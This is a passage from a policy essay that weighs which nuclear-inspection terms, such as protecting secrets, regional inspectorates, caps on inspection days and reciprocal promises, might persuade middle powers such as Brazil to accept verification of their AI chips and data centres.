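Restricting states' access could also leave inspectors knowing less. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored systems. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes, a Brazilian official, wants governments to build checks into chips, under an international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's. He hasn't argued for heavier verification in Brazil than in the United States.

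### Which nuclear terms might help?

Some of the terms that made nuclear inspection easier to accept could reduce the burdens in the acceptance test. None has been tried with AI, so how much they would help is guesswork.

Protecting secrets would probably do the most to persuade middle powers to accept heavier inspection. West Germany joined the NPT after inspectors agreed to measure material at fixed points, and Brazil opened its enrichment plant to inspectors once it could hide the centrifuges. AI inspectors could similarly count server racks and measure power use without reading anybody's code. This protection would matter less to a country that rented all its computing power from Amazon.

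Regional inspectors might make inspections less humiliating, as they did for Euratom's members and for Brazil and Argentina. Southeast Asian governments could inspect one another's data centres, and a shared inspectorate could do the paperwork for countries with few specialists. But ASEAN, the region's main organisation, has so far preferred non-binding rules on AI, according to Cai and Guan. The United States would also want its own evidence that chips weren't serving Chinese companies, so Singapore might end up with two sets of inspectors.

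With a ceiling on inspection days, a government would know the most inspection it could be asked to accept. The ceiling would do little harm in a country with one modest data centre, but in a country with many, it could leave inspectors unable to find deliberately hidden chips.

The leading AI states could also open some of their own data centres to inspection. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to inspection because industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared a commercial disadvantage, but the IAEA chose to inspect very few of the plants. A promise about AI would be more convincing if it were part of the AI treaty and set a minimum number of visits.

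### Promises that governments will remember

In the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and they still have their weapons. If the United States and China promised to limit their own AI later in return for inspections of weaker AI states now, those states would want a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

They would also doubt that they could count on the chips. Yugoslavia joined the NPT early, but the United States later demanded new terms for a reactor Yugoslavia was already building. American chip policy has changed faster. Brazil faced a limit on chip imports in January 2025, was told in May that the limit wouldn't apply, and by November 2026 needed licences. A government that opened its data centres to inspectors in exchange for chips could lose the chips when the policy next changed, after the inspectors had already learned what it had.

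The promise of security may be the hardest to believe. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, even though inspections are supposed to reassure a state's enemies. A register of the locations of large data centres would also help an air force choose targets. MIRI's draft treaty would not reassure a government that fears attack, because in some cases it lets other states attack a country that has left the treaty.
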